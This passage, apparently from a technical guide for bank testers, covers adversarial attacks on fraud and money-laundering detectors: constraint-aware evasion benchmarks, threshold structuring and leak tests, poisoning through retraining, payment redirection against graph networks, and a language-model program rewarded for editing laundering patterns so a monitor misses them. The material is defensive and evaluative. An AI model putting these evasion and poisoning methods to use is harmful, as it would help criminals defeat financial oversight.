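The 75% success rate against the random forest looks less alarming given how many cards the attacker would lose while learning to evade it. Each refusal blocks the card, so an attacker with control of every feature would lose about 255 of the first 300 cards. Without control of the histories, learning barely helped, and the attacker did about as well as by mimicry. The neural network was far easier to learn, but an attacker limited to the five accounts in the earlier threat model would still have had to stop long before the 300th attempt.

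On the public card data, Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which anonymised features the attacker could control. With half the features known but fixed and another quarter unknown, FRAUD-RLA's success rate over 4,000 attempts averaged 69% against the random forest and 96% against the neural network, compared with 35% and 28% for mimicry. A random choice of features does not correspond to any real fraudster, and the researchers also balanced the data between fraud and honest payments, unlike the data a bank's detector works on. They say a real attacker would still have to solve several problems, including categorical fields, limits on how often a card can pay, and delayed investigation. They do not consider the attack an immediate threat to any working system.

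### Building the data's rules into the attack

A search that ignores the data's rules often returns records that could not exist. The tester can throw these away at the end or stop the attack from producing them, and Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench, published in August 2026, to measure the difference. It uses four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Positive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments, anonymised | 284,807 | 0.17% |
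| IEEE-CIS online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% |
| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% (defaults) |

The loan fields have the richest set of rules, although loans are not payments. Zeng and colleagues took a tenth of each dataset, used 60% of that for training and 20% for testing, and attacked a neural network with ten steps of CAPGD. The attack could change each scaled feature by at most 0.1. They kept the data split, trained model and budget the same and varied only the protocol, or how the test handled the rules.

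In the unconstrained protocol, the attack may change anything, and every altered record counts. The filtering protocol takes the same altered records and discards the invalid ones. The constraint-aware protocol applies the rules after every step:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(clip(*x*ₜ + *m* ⊙ Δₜ)).

Δₜ is the change the attack proposes at step *t*. The mutability mask *m* has a 1 for each feature the attacker can change and a 0 for each one they cannot. The operator ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, so proposed changes to frozen features become 0. The clip function brings each feature back within the budget, and Π then repairs the record to satisfy the rules. Zeng and colleagues ran this protocol with the mask and without it (when every entry of *m* is 1).

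For example, an invented loan of £10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of £332.14 under the standard formula. If the attack changes the amount to £9,800 and the instalment to £340, the record is invalid because the two don't match at that rate and term. The repair keeps the £9,800 and replaces the instalment with £325.50, and the attack continues from the valid record.

The results for two of the datasets, averaged over three runs, were:

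| Protocol | Lending Club PR-AUC | Lending Club feasible successes | IEEE-CIS PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS feasible successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – |
| Unconstrained | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0.0 |
| Filtered afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0.0 |
| Repaired at each step | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 |
| Repaired, with mask | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 |

On the loan data, filtering makes the model look almost unaffected by the attack. The unconstrained attack changed many decisions, but it altered the instalment independently of the loan amount, and only about one in a thousand of the successful changes produced loans that satisfied the rules. An attacker who follows the rules from the start gets 2,832.3 feasible successes from a test set of about 26,800 loans. The 3.7 figure therefore reflects how bad the unconstrained attack was at producing valid loans,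 and a bank would be badly wrong to treat it as a measure of safety.

The mask has opposite effects on the two datasets because borrowers control fields that the loan model relies on, while payers control little of the useful signal. On the loans, PR-AUC under attack is 0.105 with or without the mask, so preventing changes to credit-bureau records does not weaken the attack by this measure. Its feasible successes rise because it no longer breaks rules that involve the frozen fields. On IEEE-CIS, the mask raises PR-AUC under attack from 0.079 to 0.412, close to its level with no attack. Sparkov resembles IEEE-CIS more than the loans, as the mask reduces feasible successes from 17.0 to 13.0.

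The 4.3 successes on IEEE-CIS are only as reliable as the mask, and many of that dataset's features have no public explanation. The budget also prevents the test from trying a different type of card, though a fraudster with several stolen cards could. The data store a card type as a row of zeros with a single 1. When no entry can move by more than 0.1, the original type still has at least 0.9 and every other type at most 0.1, so the repair always restores the original. The counts may also include some changes that would not help an attacker, because Zeng and colleagues count any changed decision as a success, including a good loan that the model now rejects.

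### How the protocol reorders the models

Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, which needs no gradient, to compare the neural network with XGBoost and with an ensemble (an average of logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network). A higher PR-AUC means a more robust model.

| Model | IEEE-CIS, unconstrained | IEEE-CIS, filtered | Lending Club, unconstrained | Lending Club, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
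| Neural network | **0.109** | 0.432 | 0.121 | 0.305 |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | **0.548** | **0.179** | 0.360 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 | 0.139 | **0.367** |

On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranks first for robustness under the unconstrained attack and last after filtering, while XGBoost moves from last to first. On the loan dataset, XGBoost ranks first under the unconstrained attack and the ensemble ranks first after filtering. A bank choosing a model for robustness could therefore pick any of the three, depending on the dataset and the test protocol.

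The filtered ranking seems to reflect mostly how well each model performs when it is not under attack. The neural network's filtered scores, 0.432 and 0.305, are almost identical to its scores with no attack. The unconstrained ranking has the opposite fault, because it counts failures on records that a bank's database would reject. Comparing models by the number of changed decisions gives a different result again. On the loans, the unconstrained attack changed 2,836.3 of the ensemble's decisions and only 290.3 of XGBoost's, yet the filtered ranking puts the ensemble slightly ahead. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with the rules built in, so they do not provide the ranking that a bank would most want.

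The choice of attack can matter even more than the protocol. On the anonymised card payments, XGBoost had the highest PR-AUC of the three models under Square Attack, at 0.774. Under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions, its PR-AUC fell to 0.002, about the same as random ranking. Testing with Square Attack alone would have made XGBoost look robust, although neither figure is precise because the test set contained only about ten frauds.

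### Writing up the test

Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting PR-AUC with and without the attack, the share of altered records that are valid, the number of feasible successes, and the share of changed decisions that are feasible. A bank also needs results at its own alert threshold. Suppose a test set contains 500 frauds and the model catches 400 of them. The attack gets 150 of those approved, but 30 of the 150 altered records break a rule, which leaves 120 feasible successes. The attack success rate is 120 out of 400, or 30%, and recall falls from 80% to 56%. Including the 100 frauds that the model missed without the attack would wrongly raise the success rate to 220 out of 500, or 44%.

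The test report should state which records the tester attacked and how they calculated the average. It should name the attack, its step size and the number of queries, list the features the attacker could change, and explain how the test kept records valid. For a tree model, it should include at least one query attack that does not estimate gradients. If an attack fails completely, the tester should show that it works on another model, because a wrong threshold or a zero gradient also gives the model a perfect score.

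Repeating the test matters most when the data contain few frauds. Zeng and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the data split and the training. On the anonymised card payments, the neural network's PR-AUC under CAPGD was 0.598 with a standard deviation of 0.262, so the drop from 0.683 could easily be due to chance.

Public data also limit the conclusions. The anonymised card payments cover only two days in 2013, and FraudBench does not account for the order of payments, so it cannot test attacks that rely on building up a history. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026), in a chapter of *Data Engineering for Data Science*, write that researchers have largely ignored card fraud. Other researchers' tests are also hard to reuse. Dyrmishi and colleagues found public code for only 21 of the 61 attacks they reviewed.

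FraudBench measures its budget in units of scaled data, not money, so nobody can convert its 2,832.3 successes into a loss. To estimate the loss in pounds, a bank has to rerun the attack with its own figures for the cost of each change and the gain from each approval, as in the profit-based limits described earlier.

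## Checking whether alert thresholds can be learned or shifted

Attackers can also target the bank's alert threshold. An attacker who learns the threshold can keep every payment below it, and one who can influence the bank's data may be able to move it. A tester has to look for the first threat in the payments, because if launderers know a threshold, an unusually large number of payments will fall just under it. Evidence that someone is shifting the threshold is in the data the bank uses to retrain its model or recalibrate the threshold, where missed frauds are labelled "legitimate".

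### Splitting payments to stay under a limit

Structuring means splitting a large sum into smaller ones to stay under a limit. The best-known limit is public. US banks must file a report when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day, as WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains. Someone with $45,000 in cash could avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on each of five days, though Congress made this a crime in 1986.

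A restaurant that takes $9,000 a day makes the same deposits as a launderer staying under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Under US guidance from October 2025, a transaction near $10,000 is not suspicious in itself, but banks should still be able to detect transactions split across days or institutions, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity*. Under Secretary Hurley of the US Treasury said it was inefficient and unnecessary to spend time and money reporting legitimate businesses for structuring, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds and rules that take account of how long a bank has known its customer. Launderers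 can read published rules, and lighter checks on long-standing customers would make old accounts more valuable to them.

Banks also set their own confidential thresholds, which in the United States are generally below $10,000. A launderer might learn one from an employee, or by noticing which payments led to a frozen account. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025) cites several cases of bank employees helping launderers and presents a test of whether customers behave as if a threshold has leaked.

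### Testing for a leak

The test compares the amounts that customers actually pay with a smooth curve of the amounts they would pay if nobody knew the threshold. It first converts each amount *t* to ln(*t*) − ln(*T*), where *T* is the threshold, so that the threshold falls at 0. It then sorts the amounts into bins and fits a polynomial to the bins far from the threshold, where it assumes that nobody is adjusting their payments. The polynomial gives the expected share of payments in each bin nearer the threshold. The final estimate is

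ζ = (observed − expected, summed below the threshold) + (expected − observed, summed above it).

Structuring should raise both terms, because it removes large payments and adds small ones. To allow for chance, Jensen and colleagues resample the payments 10,000 times and repeat the calculation each time. They report structuring only if at least 95% of the results are above zero.

Suppose a bank's alert threshold is £9,000, the curve predicts 1,000 payments just under it, and the bank finds 1,180. If payments are independent, a count of 1,000 typically varies by about √1,000, or 31.6, so the excess of 180 is about 5.7 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. But the curve is also an estimate. If its prediction has a standard error of 50, the combined standard error is √(1,000 + 50²), or 59, and the excess falls to 3.0 standard errors. If the prediction has a standard error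 of 100, the excess is only 1.7 standard errors.

Even a clear excess of payments below the threshold may have an innocent cause, such as a motorcycle dealer who charges £8,995, so the tester should also look above the threshold. If launderers created the 180 extra payments by splitting 60 payments of about £26,000 into three, there should be 60 fewer payments of that size than expected, whereas the dealer's sales would not cause a shortfall there.

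Jensen and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data modelled on two types of transaction at Spar Nord, a large Danish bank where Jensen worked. One dataset had 50,000 transactions and the other 250,000. When they split 0.5% of the transactions, the test detected the splitting in every setting. At 0.1%, it detected the splitting in two of three settings in the larger dataset and in none in the smaller one.

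Jensen and colleagues then applied the test to real transactions from 2019 and found no sign of structuring. The table gives ζ as a percentage of all transactions. The window is the range of amounts in which the test looks for manipulation. It always starts one bin below the threshold, at roughly half the threshold amount under their simulation settings. They varied how many bins above the threshold it covers.

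| Dataset | Bins above the threshold in the window | Simulated, no splitting | Simulated, 0.5% split | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 1 | −0.06 | 1.20 | −0.97 |
| Smaller | 2 | −0.46 | 1.05 | −3.22 |
| Larger | 1 | −0.02 | 1.25 | 0.12 |
| Larger | 2 | −0.02 | 1.50 | −0.27 |
| Larger | 3 | −0.05 | 1.88 | −0.46 |

For the larger dataset, this is fairly good evidence against structuring on the scale of 0.5%. Splitting that share of the simulated transactions raised ζ by 1.3 to 1.9 points, and adding the same amount to the real estimates would put all three well above zero. The evidence from the smaller dataset is weaker. Its estimate of −3.22 suggests that the polynomial fits the real amounts badly, and splitting 0.5% of transactions would raise it only to about −1.7, so the test would still miss the structuring.

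The bank later stopped using the threshold for the smaller type of transaction, which allowed a second check. Jensen and colleagues compared the amounts in the month before the change with those in the same month a year later and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.26). At the 2019 rate of about 4,200 of these transactions a month, the comparison can detect only gaps of about three percentage points or more in the share of payments below some amount, so it would miss splitting on the scale of 0.5%.

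A null result also cannot rule out a leak that nobody has used, or launderers who keep every payment so far below the threshold that it falls outside the window. Spar Nord had other rules that could flag smaller payments, so launderers had less reason to stay just under the threshold. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the result raises confidence in the bank's monitoring but cannot prove that it works. They advise other banks to run simulations with their own figures, because the test's sensitivity depends on the data.

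### Working out a threshold from frozen accounts

Customers usually notice when their account is frozen, but they don't learn about an alert that an analyst closes without contacting them. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models launderers who learn from freezes. The modelled launderers estimate the threshold as the lowest risk score among the frozen transactions. They then split their payments and make them less often, until the inconvenience outweighs the lower risk of detection.

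Ni and colleagues simulated this on a synthetic dataset of 1.4 million transactions. Against a fixed threshold, the launderers split payments by a factor of 2.3 and cut their frequency to 65%, and the detector's PR-AUC fell by an average of 13.7%. It fell by only 1.2% under Ni and colleagues' proposed scheme, in which banks share a model and earn regulatory credit for early, accurate warnings. The launderers then hardly changed their behaviour, because the model made adapting unprofitable.

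These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. A real launderer sees that an account is frozen but not the score that led to it, and Ni and colleagues chose the formula for the cost of adapting. Because PR-AUC averages over all thresholds, the 13.7% is also a poor guide to how much money would get past the threshold the bank actually uses. The simulation still supports the general point that a bank should expect launderers to respond to each freeze, and should test its detector on payments from launderers who have already adapted.

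### How missed fraud can shift a model

An attacker may be able to move a threshold without changing the model. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 payments a day and reviews the 1,000 with the highest scores. If an attacker sends 200 small payments designed to look suspicious enough for review, the score needed for a review rises, and 200 payments that would otherwise have been reviewed are not.

Retraining gives the attacker another way to influence the model, because undisputed frauds enter the training data as honest payments. Suppose there are 200 frauds in two weeks and the model catches 160. If the bank retrains immediately, the new model learns to accept payments like the other 40. The missed frauds also enter the victims' payment histories, so the thief's account is no longer a new payee and a larger payment looks less unusual.

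Paladini, Monti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano simulated such an attack in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023). They used 475,767 transfers from an Italian bank. About 1% were fraudulent, and most of those frauds were synthetic. They retrained six detectors every one or two weeks in simulations that each covered two months. The attacker trained a surrogate model on older transfers from the same bank, picked thirty customers, studied their past payments and then sent only transfers that the surrogate accepted. If the detector flagged a transfer, the bank protected that customer from further theft. Otherwise the transfer entered the training data as legitimate, and the attacker tried larger sums after the next retraining.

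The table gives the average amount stolen across three attack strategies, with retraining every two weeks. The countermeasure is described below.

| Detector | No knowledge | No knowledge, with countermeasure | Full knowledge | Full knowledge, with countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €54,700 | €3,800 | €294,400 | €89,200 |
| Random forest with autoencoder | €52,800 | €49,500 | €273,500 | €206,800 |
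| XGBoost | €186,700 | €1,300 | €424,300 | €102,400 |
| Logistic regression | €256,500 | €63,000 | €672,900 | €294,700 |
| Neural network | €266,800 | €113,900 | €501,600 | €326,500 |
| Support vector machine | €290,800 | €25,000 | €920,200 | €246,800 |

Without the countermeasure, the detectors eventually protected between 54% and 91% of the victims from an attacker who knew nothing about the detectors, but often only after several thefts. The successful fraudulent transfers made up 1 to 2.5 of every 10,000 transactions. An attacker can therefore profit from a model that misjudges thirty customers, even if it works as well as before for everyone else. Lunghi and colleagues' argument that fraudsters cannot inject enough transactions to matter is less reassuring for that reason.

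It is unclear how much of the theft was due to retraining. The victims' histories changed as well, and the attacker was programmed to try larger sums each time. None of the experiments included a detector that was never retrained, which would have separated these effects. Retraining weekly instead of fortnightly generally made little difference, although it nearly doubled the amount stolen when the detector was a neural network and the attacker had full knowledge.

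The simulation also assumes that no customer notices the missing money for two months, which probably exaggerates the losses. On the other hand, the detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 9% of honest transfers, more than most banks could review. A less sensitive detector would have missed more of the thefts.

Biarese's *AdvBench*, a later thesis from the same university, tested more attack methods in a similar simulation. Gradient-based attacks stole far less than methods that used only a surrogate's decisions, except when the attacker had full knowledge. Biarese attributes the gap to the less accurate surrogate used for the gradient-based attacks.

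Someone who can change the labels directly, such as a bank employee or a data supplier, doesn't need stolen accounts. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which randomly flipping 5% of labels cut an insurance-fraud model's recall from 88% to 47%. Random flipping on that scale would be easy to notice in payment data with 1% fraud, so a careful attacker would relabel only a few chosen frauds. Among 10,000 payments, flipping 5% at random would relabel 495 honest ones as fraud and 5 frauds as honest, raising the apparent fraud rate from 1% to 5.9%.

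### Training on imitation thefts

Paladini and colleagues' countermeasure is a form of adversarial training. Before each retraining, the bank takes some honest transfers and keeps their amounts and times, but replaces details that a thief could not copy, such as the payee and the internet connection. It then recomputes the features, finds the altered transfers that the current model misses, and adds them to the training data labelled as fraud.

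The countermeasure worked mainly by stopping the first theft from each victim. Once a theft had succeeded, the detector was still poor at recognising later ones. The random forest combined with an autoencoder improved little with the countermeasure, and under one attack strategy its financial losses were 32% higher than before.

False alarms rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. A detector that had wrongly flagged 50 of every 1,000 honest transfers would then flag 57 to 91. Paladini and colleagues also tried using anomaly detection to remove poisoned transfers from the training data, but this didn't consistently help because the thefts imitated the victims' normal payments.

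### Making a threshold harder to exploit

Secrecy is the cheapest protection, but in the Milan results, telling the attacker the features and the retraining schedule made no consistent difference. Against XGBoost, the average theft fell from €187,000 to €158,000 with this information, but full knowledge of the model raised it to €424,000. A bank should therefore guard the trained model and its data more carefully than the list of features. Secrecy also prevents customers from finding out why the bank refused a payment, and Jensen and colleagues warn that it can give a false sense of security. If a bank suspects a leak, it can change the threshold without announcing it and repeat the structuring test. If the excess of payments moved to just under the new threshold, that would mean the leak is continuing.

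Randomising the threshold makes a leak less useful. Suppose a launderer wants to move £64,000 in eight payments of £8,000. With a fixed threshold of £9,000, all eight pass. If the bank instead draws a new threshold between £7,000 and £9,000 for every payment, each has an even chance of being flagged, and the chance that all eight pass is 1 in 256. To be safe, the launderer has to keep each payment under £7,000 and make ten of them.

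If honest customers make 2,000 payments a month in that range, spread evenly, the bank must review about 1,000 more payments a month. With a randomly drawn threshold, the bank also treats identical payments differently, which is hard to justify to customers. An auditor can check a decision only if the bank has recorded the threshold it drew.

Adding up payments over a week or a month would catch those ten payments, unless the launderer reroutes some of the money through other accounts. But a café that deposits £1,500 of takings on 26 days a month reaches a total of £39,000, so the bank also has to know what is normal for each business. In Ni and colleagues' model, a bank that monitors more closely than its rivals also loses deposits, because customers dislike delays, mistaken freezes and loss of privacy.

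A bank can also watch for probing, such as payments that rise until one is refused and then continue just below the refused amount. Honest customers sometimes do the same when a payment fails, so this pattern is a better reason for a review than for an automatic freeze.

### Controlling the data used for retraining

Waiting before using new labels gives customers time to report fraud. Suppose customers of the invented bank report 30 of the 40 frauds it missed within six weeks. Waiting that long would cut wrong labels from 40 to 10, but the model would always be at least six weeks behind changes in customers' behaviour. The bank can shorten the delay for confirmed frauds, since an attacker gains nothing from having those labelled correctly.

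Reviewing a random sample of approved payments can reveal frauds that nobody has reported, but if one approved payment in 5,000 is a missed fraud, analysts have to check about 5,000 payments to find one. They will find more frauds by concentrating on payments just below the threshold and on new payees who receive growing sums from the same customer.

Automatic screening of the training data is a weaker safeguard. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) found that, in models that predict a quantity, attackers who balanced damage against the risk of detection could get past common defences. In some cases, the defended model performed worse than an unprotected one. A new defence that accounts for the model's uncertainty did better, but the paper did not test it on fraud detectors.

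*FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing attacks on machine-learning systems, provides useful questions for an auditor: how often the owner retrains the model, how thoroughly they check the training data, and what feedback an attacker can see. The auditor should also ask for a copy of each past model and its training data, so that the bank can return to an earlier version if it discovers poisoning. The bank can compare each new model with the last by testing both on a fixed set of verified frauds that is never used for training. An attack on thirty customers may barely change the overall result, so the bank should also check whether the new model accepts larger payments to recently added payees than the old one did.

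## Testing laundering detectors that read transaction networks

A launderer who keeps every payment under the alert threshold still has to move the money between accounts, and the route can reveal the scheme. The money might go from one account to ten others, be combined in a twelfth and return to its owner. A detector that looks only at each account's totals can miss this, so researchers have built detectors that use the whole network of accounts and payments. Launderers can respond by changing the network, for instance by sending the money to a different account.

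### How a graph neural network scores a payment

A graph neural network treats each account as a point and each payment as an arrow from sender to receiver. *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (Egressy, von Niederhäusern and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works in three steps. First, the network sends each account's neighbours a message, which is a list of numbers summarising what it has computed about that account so far. Second, it combines the messages arriving at each account, for example by adding them up. Third, it uses the result to update that account's summary. One round of these steps brings in information from an account's direct neighbours, and a second round adds information from their neighbours.

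Suppose account C receives three payments of £900 from A and one of £2,000 from B, then sends £4,500 to D. After one round, C's summary can reflect that £4,700 came in and £4,500 went out. To score the payment from C to D, the network combines the payment's details with the summaries of both accounts, so the score can reflect that C passed on 96% of what it received.

In the basic design, messages travel only in the direction of the payments, so C's summary would contain nothing about the money C sent. Egressy and colleagues add a second set of messages that travel backwards. They also mark the account under examination, which helps the network detect when a message has returned to that account through a loop of payments.

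A network that pools C's four incoming payments can find the largest payment (£2,000, from B) but not the largest sender (A, with £2,700 across three payments). It also cannot tell whether C has two senders or four. Egressy and colleagues solve this by numbering the senders at each account, so A's three payments all carry a 1 and B's carries a 2. Merging A's payments into one would also work, but the network could then not score each payment separately. Real account numbers would separate the senders too, but a model could memorise the criminal accounts in its training data.

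*MEGA* (Bilgi and Atasu, 2024) combines each sender's payments, then combines the senders. Bilgi and Atasu tested whether this grouping mattered by shuffling which payments the model grouped together while keeping every payment's details. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, fell in all eight comparisons, by between 4 and 36 percentage points. These detectors therefore rely heavily on who paid whom, which a launderer can partly control.

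### Redirecting payments among criminal accounts

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when launderers use that control. It uses two of the synthetic datasets that Altman, Blanuša and colleagues generated at IBM for *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023). Their generator simulates people, companies and banks, gives some of them criminal income, and labels every payment made with that income. One dataset has 5.1 million payments, of which 0.10% are illicit, and the other has 6.9 million, of which 0.05% are illicit.

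The attacker can change only the receiver of an illicit payment, not its sender, amount or time, and cannot change honest payments. The new receiver must be another criminal account, meaning any account that sends or receives at least one illicit payment. The attack is white-box, so the attacker knows the trained model, the whole network and which payments are illicit. The test portion of the first dataset has 1,611 illicit payments and 6,357 criminal accounts, which give far too many combinations to try one by one.

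Earlier attacks on graph networks used a table with one cell for each pair of accounts. All of A's payments to C would share a cell, so the attack could not move just one of them. In IBM's data, pairs of accounts with several payments between them account for over 91% of all transactions. Heijmans and colleagues therefore gave each payment its own column, with −1 for the sender and +1 for the receiver, and let the attack use fractions while it searched. If payment *j* has a probability *pⱼ* of moving, and *Qⱼᵢ* is the probability that account *i* would be its new receiver, the column contains

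- −1 for the sender,
- 1 − *pⱼ* for the current receiver, and
- *pⱼQⱼᵢ* for every other account *i*.

For example, if a payment has a 0.4 chance of being redirected, and would then go to D with probability 0.75 or to E with probability 0.25, its column contains 0.6 for the current receiver, 0.3 for D and 0.1 for E. These numbers can change gradually, so the attack can follow the model's gradient. After each step, it adjusts the redirection probabilities so that their sum doesn't exceed the permitted number of redirections. Finally, it uses the probabilities to draw 50 sets of redirected payments and keeps the set that lowers PR-AUC most.

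The main detector was Multi-GIN, a version of Egressy and colleagues' design with two rounds of message passing. The attack cut its PR-AUC by up to a fifth when the attacker could redirect up to half of the illicit payments, and by less than 5% when the attacker redirected no more than 5% of them. Random redirection did much less damage, even though it followed the same rules and kept the best of 50 draws. Most of the harm therefore came from choosing which payments to redirect and who would receive them.

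The small drop in PR-AUC when an attacker redirects 5% of the illicit payments could mean that the attack hid a few of those payments or most of them. Even if the model missed every redirected payment, PR-AUC would fall by only about 5%. A gang responsible for 16 of the 1,611 payments cares only whether those 16 are caught. A bank needs to know how many of the redirected payments it would have flagged before the attack but would now miss at the threshold it uses.

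The damage also varied greatly between detectors and datasets. Heijmans and colleagues attacked a second detector, Multi-PNA, which combines messages in several ways. Redirecting half of the illicit payments cut its PR-AUC by about 3% on the first dataset and 24% on the second, compared with 2% and 4% for random redirection. Each figure averages three attacks, but the main results for each dataset come from a single trained model, so retraining might change them.

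An attacker who could redirect anybody's payment to any account would do far more damage. Redirecting 10% of all payments cut Multi-GIN's PR-AUC by between 39% and 70% across four IBM datasets, and random redirection alone cut it by between 19% and 64%. But on the smallest dataset, 10% is about 86,000 payments, over fifty times the number of illicit ones. No launderer could redirect that many, and Heijmans and colleagues call this setting implausible.

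### Hiding the attack from a count of loops

A bank might notice an attack because it changes the network as a whole. Heijmans and colleagues examined this in separate tests on artificial networks of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. The detector had to find eleven patterns, such as loops and fans. In these tests, the attacker could redirect any payment.

The attack includes a penalty for changing the number of loops that involve two or three accounts. To count the loops, let *A* be a table with a 1 wherever one account has paid another, and 0 elsewhere. The diagonal of *A*² counts two-step routes that return to their starting point. Two accounts that have paid each other form one loop but add 1 to the diagonal for each account, so the number of two-account loops is the diagonal total divided by 2. For three accounts, the number of loops is the diagonal total of *A*³ divided by 3.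 Longer routes can revisit an account, which makes the formula overcount, so the penalty covers only loops of up to three accounts.

With 10% of payments redirected, the detector's average PR-AUC fell from 99% to 79.5% without the penalty and to 80.4% with a light one. The light penalty greatly reduced the change in the loop counts, so a bank that monitored only those two totals could miss an attack that was almost as damaging. Checking where the loops occur might still reveal the attack, because breaking one loop and creating another elsewhere changes their locations but not the total. Heijmans and colleagues did not use the penalty on the IBM data, so these tests do not show whether a launderer could preserve the counts there.

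The average also hides large differences between patterns. For loops of five or six accounts, PR-AUC fell from nearly perfect to below 60%, while it fell much less for some other patterns. Part of this fall may come from outdated labels rather than worse detection. The attack's formulas compare the detector's outputs with the labels from before the attack, so if a redirected payment breaks a loop, the correct output "no loop" counts as an error. This problem does not arise in the IBM tests, where a redirected payment is still illicit.

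### What adversarial training restored

In the pattern tests, adversarial training raised PR-AUC under the 10% attack from 80% to about 88%, recovering less than half of the loss. Performance without an attack stayed near 99%. Training against attacks that redirected only 0.5% of payments worked almost as well as training against stronger ones.

The defence worked better on the IBM data. Heijmans and colleagues trained the Multi-GIN further on networks in which the attack had redirected 20% of the illicit payments. When the attacker then redirected half of them, the model's PR-AUC fell only about as much as the undefended model's had under random redirection. The strength of the attack used in training also mattered more on these data. On the first dataset, a model trained against 10% redirection did worse at every level of attack than one trained against 20%. With no attack, neither version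 of the training changed PR-AUC by more than 1.3 percentage points.

Training the model against an implausible attacker, who can redirect other people's payments as well as their own, lowered PR-AUC by 2.0 to 6.5 points when there was no attack, a larger loss than training against a realistic attacker caused. On two of the four datasets, the defended model was worse than the original until the attacker redirected more than 2% of all payments. A bank that trains its model this way may therefore catch less ordinary laundering.

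### Laundering patterns that adapt to a monitor

Heijmans and colleagues' attacker cannot add accounts, split a payment or change its date. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TransXion*, allow all of these. They start with clusters of laundering transactions and let a program built on a language model edit them. It can insert intermediaries, merge similar accounts, spread money across more recipients, or adjust amounts and times. A separate detector, the monitor, evaluates the cluster before and after each edit, and the program earns a reward of

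*R* = validity + λ(*S*before − *S*after),

where *S* combines several measures of the monitor's performance, λ sets how much a drop in it counts, and the validity term penalises edits that are impossible to carry out. The program tries several sequences of edits on the same cluster and learns to prefer those that earn more than the group's average.

Chen and colleagues then insert each finished cluster into a simulated economy, matching its accounts to customers with suitable profiles. The resulting dataset covers a year and contains about 3 million transactions, of which 4,641 are laundering. Multi-GIN's average precision, a common estimate of PR-AUC, was 0.29 on this dataset, compared with 0.64 on IBM's. The detectors had been trained on earlier transactions from the same simulation, so the adapted patterns were not entirely new to them.

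Not all of the difference is due to adaptation, because the two simulated economies differ in many ways. One of the tree-based models, LightGBM, even ranked laundering below honest payments more often than above them (its ROC-AUC was 0.41, where random ranking gives 0.50). That suggests a problem with the model or its training as well as difficult data. A fairer test applied the edits to IBM's own data:

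| Version of IBM's data | Multi-GIN, average precision | XGBoost, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.638 | 0.376 |
| Edited without feedback from a monitor | 0.538 | 0.401 |
| Edited after training with a monitor | 0.512 | 0.328 |
| Edited after training with a tree-based monitor | 0.430 | – |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the monitor's feedback is necessary to make laundering consistently harder to detect. The XGBoost results support this, since edits without feedback made laundering easier to detect. For Multi-GIN, however, edits without feedback produced about four fifths of the drop shown in the third row. The last row matters most for a bank that relies on secrecy, because feedback from a tree-based model produced laundering that was also hard for a graph network to detect.

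### Missing and outdated labels

The IBM data have a label for every illicit payment, but no bank can identify them all. AMLGENTEX, a simulator built by Östman and colleagues, lets a tester remove or corrupt some of the labels. It can mislabel accounts at random, fail to flag members of a known laundering pattern, or flag innocent accounts because they dealt with a launderer. The published experiments varied only the number of labels. They used 100,000 accounts at 12 simulated banks over 16 weeks, with 1,850 accounts involved in laundering.

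Detection worsened as labels became scarcer. Two graph networks performed best overall but also gained the most from extra labels, so a bank with few confirmed cases may benefit less from switching to one. With 60% of the labels, average precision was close to 0.15 across thresholds that caught more than 60% of launderers. At that precision, about 17 of every 20 flagged accounts would be innocent. Precision was low partly because Östman and colleagues tuned the simulated laundering to be very hard for a decision tree to detect.

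Labels can also arrive late. Östman and colleagues explain that banks seldom hear promptly whether a report led to a conviction, and launderers may have changed their methods by the time the bank finds out. Their experiments did not simulate this delay, but one shows its likely effect. The simulated launderers used three patterns for eight weeks and then switched to three others. Models trained on the first eight weeks generally did worse the further the test period moved into the second eight. Performance recovered briefly around the halfway point, because some of the new patterns begin with the same fans as the old ones. A bank that tested its model then could wrongly conclude that the old labels were still good enough.

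### Where the tests overstate the danger

Heijmans and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the bank's model and network. This is unrealistic and makes their results too pessimistic for the bank, though it is hard to say by how much. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that attackers can do without the bank's own model, but the program in that study still needed a working detector and repeated measurements of its performance on labelled data, whereas a real launderer mostly learns only that an account has been frozen.

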